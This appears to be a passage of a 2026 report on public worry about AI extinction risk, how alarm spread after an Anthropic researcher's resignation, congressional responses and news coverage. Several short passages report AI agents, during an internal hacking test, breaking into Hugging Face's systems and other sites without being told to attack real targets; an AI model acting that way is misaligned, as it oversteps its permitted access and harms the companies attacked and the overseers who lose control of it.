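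A ranking of fears looks very different. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article on a Greek news site, reports on the Chapman University Survey of American Fears of 1,221 adults in April 2026. The fear that AI will harm politics came third, at 51.9%, and the fear that it will harm the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. The headline is that AI entered the top ten for the first time, but this was also the first year the survey included questions specifically about fears of AI.

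Chapman measured what people fear, while Shor measured which issues they consider important. A person can fear many things at once, so one fear can rank high without displacing another. When people judge issues by importance, they have to weigh AI against the cost of living. Also, neither of the two AI fears in Chapman's top ten is about extinction.

#### The midterm elections

The elections of 3 November were a harder test of the public's worry, because voting is an action. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its exit poll that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. But a voter can call any number of things a major factor, and when CBS News asked for the single most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

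Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of worry about AGI. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their communities and invited opponents to explain why in their own words. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that about 65% were opposed. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Most of the objections would also apply to any big, noisy factory that uses a lot of water.

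CBS found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres. But in Annenberg's survey, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months while expectations of AI stayed flat, so growing fear of AI can't easily explain the rise. News of local building projects and electricity bills probably explains more of it.

### Why worried people carry on

Taken literally, Politico's 17% means that tens of millions of Americans are almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity. Presumably, few of them have changed their daily routines because of it.

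Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, blames the way researchers talk. He accepts that they are sincere, but thinks they don't sound it. One of his examples is a long, careful social media post by Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, who wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg argues that most people would be terrified if they believed this, so they find the calm very strange. He finds it easier to believe the Stop AI protesters, some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

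His explanation may hold for some listeners, but the polls suggest that disbelief is less common than he thinks. Part of his evidence that few outsiders take the warnings seriously is that an audience laughed at his question during a tech critic's book talk, but that audience isn't typical of the public. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Ordinary people who accept the warnings also seem just as calm as the researchers.

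Many people may not hold the belief firmly. Annenberg compared each person's answers about AI's impact on the country in its two surveys and found a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Quite a few people must have changed their answers within four months, even though the overall result barely moved. Someone who is unsure what they think about AI in general is unlikely to make major life changes because of how they rated its worst possible outcome.

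#### Nothing obvious to do

People can firmly believe in the danger and still not know what to do about it. Unlike a worried smoker, who can quit, a worried accountant can't noticeably change the chance of human extinction by giving up ChatGPT. The AP reporters spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up the film *Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

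People usually address problems of this kind by voting, but about 4 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Politicians may know no more about their options than voters do. Mowshowitz quotes an account of a meeting in Washington at which members of Congress asked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, how much time they had and what they should do.

So the fact that people carry on as before is weak evidence that they don't mean what they tell pollsters. In the Chapman survey, 58% of Americans said they were afraid of the United States becoming involved in another world war. Most of them also carry on as before, and few commentators conclude that their fear is fake.

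#### Somebody else's problem

The danger could also be easier to live with if it seems distant. Distance in time doesn't fit the evidence well, because many Americans expect expert-level AI soon, though they may not be confident in those dates.

Personal distance fits the data better. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but only 49% called it bad for them personally. Annenberg's figures on work show a larger gap. In June–July, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years, but in February–March only 29% were worried about losing their own job or having their hours cut. About 30% of that sample wasn't working, so the figure for people with jobs was roughly 41%, still well below 58%. People can easily believe that AI will take other people's jobs and not their own, but it is harder for them to exempt themselves from human extinction.

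In the Chapman survey, 51.8% were afraid of someone they love becoming seriously ill, almost exactly the share who feared that AI would harm politics. For most people, though, a worry like illness is more immediate, because a sick parent needs a lift to the hospital on a particular day and nothing about AI has a deadline like that.

#### A useful thing to fear

People also find AI useful, which isn't true of most dangers. The podcast page *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, argues that after the warnings of 2023 people "moved on" and began using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. Gallup's results partly fit that account. The share of people seeing more harm than good in AI fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, but then rose again, even though people by then knew more about AI.

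People who use AI a lot are less gloomy about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it, and this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

The same data offer weak evidence that some people are avoiding AI. Between the two surveys, the share of adults who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. But expectations of AI didn't get worse over those months, and near-daily use fell most among people under 30, from 25% to 14%. The second survey ran from mid-June to mid-July, so many of these younger adults may have been on holiday from school or university.

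## How did alarm about AGI spread beyond researchers?

Early warnings about AGI reached governments and people who already followed technology. It took until September 2026 for one to reach Bible study groups and the sidelines of a school hockey match.

### Open letters, a scenario and a book

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone could sign it, and more than 30,000 people did, though the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy calls them all experts. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton left Google the same month so he could talk freely about the danger.

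Politicians responded to the alarm in a limited way. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and senators formed a bipartisan working group, which recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and safeguards. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press article, reports that little followed. President Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office.

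In 2024, several safety researchers left OpenAI. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that much of the public saw the departures as internal company drama, because OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few months earlier.

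The main warnings of 2025 were longer works. The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in September. Both found readers, but Soares said a year later that the message never "broke containment" until then. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025 and fell back abruptly on 2 August. Those dates don't match either publication, and such sudden changes look more like a quirk of the data than a wave of public interest.

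The book had a small readership, but according to Mowshowitz, it convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, that AI is an existential risk. Casar later proposed a ban on superintelligence.

### Early 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His post got about a million views in 48 hours. An essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, "Something Big Is Happening", also went viral early that year. Shumer began by asking readers to think back to February 2020, just before the pandemic, according to *Gândirea apocaliptică*, Antena 3's Romanian version of a New York Times article.

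The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher, came out in March. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) describes its plot in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*. When Roher's wife becomes pregnant, he asks AI experts whether it is right to have a child now. The safety researchers frighten him, the optimists cheer him up, and he then confronts three of the people building AI. He begs Altman to promise that it will go well, and Altman immediately replies that he can't. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tells him that the train won't stop and that anyone who stands in front of it will get run over.

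Roher's film initially had less impact than he had hoped. In September, friends and relatives began calling him to ask how worried they should be.

### The summer's incidents

In July, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI had been running an internal test of the agents' hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. PBS (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made announcements about rogue models roughly a week apart. By early October, yomoyomo was also citing a similar break-in by Google's Gemini and an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into an Australian government health insurance site.

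Later in July, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatures, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports more than 1,300.

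By August, the public had a real incident to think about, and over a thousand insiders were asking for help in slowing down. This worried people in Washington, but extinction was still a minor topic elsewhere.

### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was a 27-year-old Briton who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. The Free Press Journal reports that he changed companies because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and moved into safety research there a week before he quit.

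"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any rival would be less careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they were under but never said it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* quotes his suggestion that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

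One widely repeated line was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Taken literally, this is a claim about what the speaker's colleagues think. An ordinary reader can't check whether AI could kill everyone, but can ask the people building it whether they believe so.

Some of them answered within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes them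 in full. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Their answers don't exactly match Coxon's claim, since Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, not 2030, and a 10% chance is too low to call an expectation. But they all agreed that the danger was real, and two of them still worked for the company that Coxon had just accused of gambling with people's lives.

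#### Amodei's response

Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei went further in an essay published on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what its rivals did. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that the industry should slow down.

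yomoyomo, who had just watched Amodei compare AI to an unstoppable train, was taken aback. The change was less sudden than it looked, though. Two days before Coxon's thread, Pachocki had argued that labs should slow down voluntarily and that binding rules might have to make all of them do so. The outcry probably affected when Amodei published and how fast his rivals agreed, more than what any of them thought.

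### Who heard the warning

The thread had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. By Thursday, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the count at 142 million and Forlini (2026) put it at over 150 million. The following week, Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI reported over 170 million. These figures count views rather than people, so someone who sees a post twice is counted twice. Lichtenberg at one point treats them as "over 100 million accounts", which overstates the audience.

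Television brought the story to people who don't use X. CNN, CBS and Fox News all interviewed Coxon. Jimmy Kimmel wondered on his late-night show why nobody was taking the issue more seriously. The singer Sheryl Crow wrote about it on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Joe Rogan interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on his podcast.

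A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times, describes how people reacted to the news in everyday life. Two parents stopped Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on. In Miami, the Reverend Christopher Benek got several questions about AI at a Wednesday Bible study. Erez Kaminski, whose company sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, said about half of his customers brought up anxieties about AI in calls that week. His staff decided over dinner to review all their risk-management systems.

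These stories don't show how common the reaction was, because reporters who look for panicked people will find some. The Journal also found calmer people. A counsellor in Detroit sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats, where some friends agreed with her and others thought she was being weird. Sean Byrnes, who coaches the heads of technology startups, talked to about a dozen chief executives at an event that Thursday, and none took the threat to humanity seriously. He thinks they see too many of AI's mistakes to find it plausible.

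Wikipedia traffic and book sales are better measures of interest, because they reflect people who went looking for an argument rather than people who happened to scroll past one. Daily traffic to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record for the page, though it is hard to tell how many readers that means without the usual figure. Soares's publisher told him that his book sold more copies on the Wednesday than in a normal week.

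### Why this warning broke through

Coxon was neither the first nor the most senior insider to resign with a warning. The view counts for the older posts below come from Lichtenberg's article in Fortune. They may be rough, because Fortune's journalists disclose that they used generative AI for research, but the gap between the counts is so large that this hardly matters.

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
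|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | 142 million in about 36 hours |

Coxon and Sharma make a useful comparison because they left the same company only seven months apart. Any convincing explanation has to involve something that changed between February and September, or a difference between the two men's messages. It also has to explain why the employees' July letter, with many more senior names on it, had so little effect.

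#### The incidents and the colleagues

The summer's incidents pass the first test. They happened after Sharma left, and people who reacted to Coxon repeatedly mentioned them. Marks cited them in his thread. Rakesh Shah, a vice president at the cybersecurity company Quest Software, told the Journal that the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic posts together had changed his conversations with customers, who were now preparing to be hacked. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own the week Coxon resigned.

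The July letter came out just after the attack, which shows that incidents alone weren't enough to spread alarm. But the letter was also mild. Its signatories asked the government to support pacing tools, which is much less alarming than saying that the technology could kill everyone by 2030. Leike's post was also less alarming than Coxon's, although Lichtenberg calls the two "nearly identical". Leike complained about his employer's priorities, and a reader could agree with all of it without fearing for their life.

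There is also good evidence that confirmation by colleagues helped spread the alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and none of the earlier departures had a comparable reply. The Journal reported that posts by Coxon and a colleague had hundreds of millions of views between them, which suggests that the reply alone drew tens of millions. But Hubinger replied so quickly that his effect can't be separated from Coxon's using the view counts.

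#### The equity

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he couldn't easily be accused of talking up their value. He explained this in an interview on the Wednesday, but the thread already had over 115 million views by the time Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it, so it wasn't what made him famous. It did make him more believable, and may have helped him in the television interviews that followed. He still held shares in OpenAI, however, which became a problem for him later.

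#### Data centres and the midterms

Lichtenberg favours the explanation that the public had turned against AI companies over data centres. In three polling series, opinion moved from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, more than 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area. People who already disliked the industry may well have been more willing to believe the worst about it.

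This explanation fits the dates, but so would anything else that grew over the summer. Most opponents of data centres are worried about local problems rather than superintelligence, and they could have shared a post about electricity bills instead. The backlash explains the politicians' reaction better than the public's. Members of Congress had just watched Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties, move to restrict an industry that both had welcomed.

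Similarly, the midterm elections gave candidates a reason to respond quickly, but they don't explain why tens of millions of people looked at a post overnight. When Leike left OpenAI less than six months before a presidential election, few candidates seem to have noticed.

#### Chance and a good start

Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the cascade. Suppose the first few people to see a post find it only slightly convincing but happen to share it. The next readers see that others are sharing it, so they find it more credible than they would have otherwise. After enough rounds, people are mostly responding to each other. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call one version of this an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because it keeps coming up. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. If this is what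 happened, small accidents in the first hour, such as which large account shared the thread, could have greatly changed how far it spread.

A single event can't test this, although Coxon's surprise at the response is consistent with it. He had help at the start from the Wall Street Journal, which published its story shortly before he posted, and from CNN, which interviewed him the same evening. But Hinton got similar coverage in the New York Times in 2023 without comparable results, so publicity can't be the whole explanation. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies but made the decision himself, and he denied that anybody could have manufactured the reaction.

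According to the best-supported account, the incidents made the danger seem real, and Hubinger made Coxon hard to dismiss. Luck could still explain much of the difference between 10 million views and 170 million.

### Did the attention last?

In the weeks after the thread, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought progress was already too fast. In the same period, a legal group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Barack Obama called for red lines around truly autonomous, self-improving agents.

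The warnings continued into November and reached a different audience. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. On 13 November Coxon posted a chart, apparently from Anthropic's presentation to investors, that showed the company's training efficiency rising faster and faster. He called it "insane" and asked for a pause in the coming year. The post passed one million views, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026).

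That is less than 1% of the September figure, and about what Sharma's resignation got in February. The comparison is a little unfair, because the chart was technical and its vertical axis had no numbers. Omar Khattab of MIT called it literally devoid of content. Still, the same man was making much the same argument about the same company, and he reached a much smaller audience.

His own image had suffered too. At Stanford on 9 November he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he liked money, and after days of mockery he promised to give their value to AI safety organisations. Ten days later he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on the company's first day on the stock market. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that investors had just bought shares at a price that valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and that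 the company was worth $1.3 trillion by the close. Coxon told the AFP news agency that only political action could now slow the companies down.

### What politicians did

Some politicians had begun before Coxon. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The attack probably affected the bill's timing more than its contents, since two days is very little time to draft one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies whose systems cost over $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year would have to keep the ability to shut them down and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines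 of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

As written, the bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

After 8 September, politicians used much stronger language. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued loudly for beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites sources who said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a safety bill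 that Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate.

Senators also held a hearing on rogue AI, with Kokotajlo and the president of METR among the witnesses. An enthusiastic observer whom Mowshowitz quotes thought every senator there wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should simply ban recursive self-improvement.

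Very little of this became law. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. The House was starting a seven-week recess, and Trump still opposed regulation. On 23 September, Casar and Bernie Sanders proposed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and their ban on superintelligence, setting out a position for the next Congress.

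The elections improved their prospects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing. He wants strong AI laws, so he has some reason to rate AI's influence highly, but he doesn't claim that it decided the result.

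Congress still found it easier to legislate on data centres than on AGI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of supplying data centres. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of the month. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing the most capable models, to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author hadn't yet accepted the changes.

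But attention lasted longer in Congress than on X. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, partly to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Senator John Hickenlooper, who complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything", asked for a select committee on AI. Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel in the House because it would take work away from their own committees.

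Trump's veto is a bigger obstacle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House from January. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

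## How do news organisations amplify or dampen the alarm?

Before September 2026, most news about AI had nothing to do with extinction, and much of it was favourable. People who complain that the press is obsessed with killer robots are probably remembering the most striking stories rather than typical ones.

### What the counts show

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 27 countries and draws on 42,853 English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise every harm the articles mentioned, and it found at least one in 16,312 of them, or 38%. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

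| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, fake election news | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

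(The paper's abstract puts content safety ahead of cognitive risks, but its results have them the other way round.)

Existential risk therefore appeared in fewer than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Its exact rank matters less, because a check found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of harms in a plainly wrong category, and the researchers left out six further categories that it couldn't sort reliably. They also couldn't collect articles behind paywalls, so free news sites are probably overrepresented.

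*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared news coverage in six countries, using 12,385 articles that mentioned a harm. In the United States and South Africa, the most common worries were socioeconomic and environmental. In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, they were about people misusing AI, such as for disinformation or cyberattacks.

About 20% of the American articles mentioned failures or limitations of AI systems. This category includes both extinction and chatbots whose safeguards users can easily break, so the figure doesn't contradict the 7%. The two papers have the same authors, database and dates, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

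Within that category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about AI wiping out humanity, and left-leaning ones about the shortcomings of products like ChatGPT. In the 27-country sample, 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% from left-leaning ones. But in the ABC poll of October 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, so people evidently don't just adopt the fears they read about in their own side's press.

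North American news is more negative about AI than news elsewhere, but it is also more negative about other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 news organisations. They estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in China, India and the Middle East. For other subjects, the figures were 41% and 15–25%, so North American articles were less often negative about AI than about other subjects.

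Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles on AI were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when they adjusted for how negative each article was. That adjustment may remove too much, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence that the negativity is mostly a habit of North American journalism.

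João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil wrote about AI between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, because journalists gave too little space to people who wanted to resist AI altogether. The coverage could also leave readers alarmed but passive, since people who think a dangerous technology is inevitable have little reason to demand that politicians stop it.

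### Mostly favourable or mostly apocalyptic?

Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, concludes from the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that coverage of AI is mostly led by industry and generally positive. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies also found largely positive evaluations of AI, contrary to computer scientists' frequent complaint that the press is relentlessly negative about it.

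The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt instead describes an "AI panic", in which journalists play up the possibility of extinction and so draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Nielsen agrees that some journalists do this. He adds that early British headlines about generative AI, which swung between great promise and imminent danger, may be closer to her description. Most of the studies he relies on predate ChatGPT.

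More recent figures come from CARMA, a commercial firm that analyses media coverage and advises companies on communications. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles published by 500 major outlets between January and June 2026. CARMA rated 47% of the coverage positive and 28% negative, compared with 57% and 13% in 2025. The negative stories were mostly about things like lawsuits, fake images, job losses and military uses of AI. Coverage of risks was generally measured in tone, and loss of human oversight, the leading risk in 2025, had fallen behind cybercrime and misinformation.

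CARMA gives little detail on how it judged tone, and because it sells advice on reputation, it has some reason to report that reputations are in danger. The doubling of negative coverage is therefore less certain than the finding that favourable stories still outnumbered unfavourable ones.

So Nielsen is probably right about the average article up to the summer of 2026. Weiss-Blatt may still be right about what people remember, because a content analysis gives an inside-page story about a product launch the same weight as a front-page story about the end of humanity.

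Favourable coverage can also prepare people for alarm. The British researchers thought the articles they read in 2018 encouraged readers to expect a set of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". A reader who has absorbed that message for years already believes AI will be extremely powerful, and only has to be persuaded that nobody can control it.

### How a warning becomes news

#### Who journalists quote

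Chief executives made up 30% of the commentators in CARMA's sample, other senior executives 25%, and academics 14%. Executives are easy to quote, and AI companies know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does.

Bode, a freelance technology journalist, calls the result "CEO said a thing!" journalism. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, enthusiastically recommends Bode's critique in *CEO said a thing!*. A reader replied to Marcus with a less sinister explanation than media owners protecting the rich. The reader argued that "CEO says a cool thing" gets more clicks and is quicker to write than the same story with a note that it probably won't happen.

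Reporters' habit of repeating executives' claims usually dampens alarm, because executives mostly talk about productivity and growth. But if the head of an AI company says that AI might kill people, reporters will repeat that too.

#### Something has to happen

When a danger has no date, editors have no reason to run the story today rather than next month. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor quoted in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, says "the system rewards what's new to the marketplace." Companies' constant releases generate coverage, she says, but follow-up reporting on whether the products worked is missing.

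Coxon's argument was old, but his resignation gave reporters a new story with a named person, a date and a dispute with a famous company. He also spoke in lines that suited television, such as "Imagine suddenly a million drones activate all over the world." Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he had a Wikipedia article the day after he posted, though Wikipedia requires significant coverage of its subjects.

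Journalists tend to follow each other in covering a story that is already getting attention. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow that they swarm because a subject that fills their own social media feeds seems to be what the whole world is talking about.

#### The appeal of a threat

Frightening stories attract readers, and newspapers have long covered fears about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. But only 3% of AI articles between 2022 and 2024 mentioned extinction, so editors seem to need an event as well as a threat.

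#### One expert from each side

A reporter who can't judge a technical claim can quote one expert who accepts it and one who rejects it. This works well when experts are evenly divided, but it misled people about climate change for years, because pairing one sceptic with one climate scientist made a broad consensus look like an open dispute.

With AI, the same habit could leave some people too frightened and others too relaxed. Imagine ten researchers, one of whom puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, one at zero, and the other eight at between 1% and 10%. A producer who wants a lively argument will invite the first two. Viewers then hear only the extremes and miss the most common view, that catastrophe is unlikely but too likely to ignore. None of the content analyses above measured how often journalists pair experts like this.

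### The coverage of September 2026

CNN, Fox News and the Wall Street Journal approached the extinction claim differently, at least in a few prominent items.

After interviewing Coxon, CNN had Anderson Cooper ask Dario Amodei, Coxon's former boss, whether he honestly believed AI could kill all humans. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, reports that Amodei agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei thought there was some chance of things going wrong, but not such a high one, and he gave no number.

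Fox News also gave Coxon airtime, and he told its presenter Bret Baier that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent systems. Fox News' column *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) was more sceptical, describing him as "a guy no one's ever heard of" and asking why the companies don't just slow down by themselves. It then reports that President Trump said his only concern about AI was losing to China, and that David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, doubted that the companies' motives for slowing down were purely altruistic. Neither man's comments address whether AI can be controlled. The columnist admits that journalists have "little idea how serious that threat is".

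The Journal broke the story of the resignation and then reported on the reaction. It mentioned catastrophes short of extinction, such as cyberattacks that bring down power grids or financial systems. It also connected the alarm to opposition to data centres and to Flock Safety's AI surveillance cameras. *Mishmash* (2026), a post on a small personal blog, objects that people oppose the cameras because they dislike government surveillance, and data centres because of their water and electricity use. The objection is fair at least for data centres, since most opponents gave pollsters reasons of that kind. Grouping these complaints with the alarm makes fear of AI look more widespread than it is.

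In these items, CNN asked whether the insiders meant what they said, Fox asked what they stood to gain, and the Journal asked how everyone else was reacting, but none assessed whether the insiders were right.

#### The charge of lazy journalism

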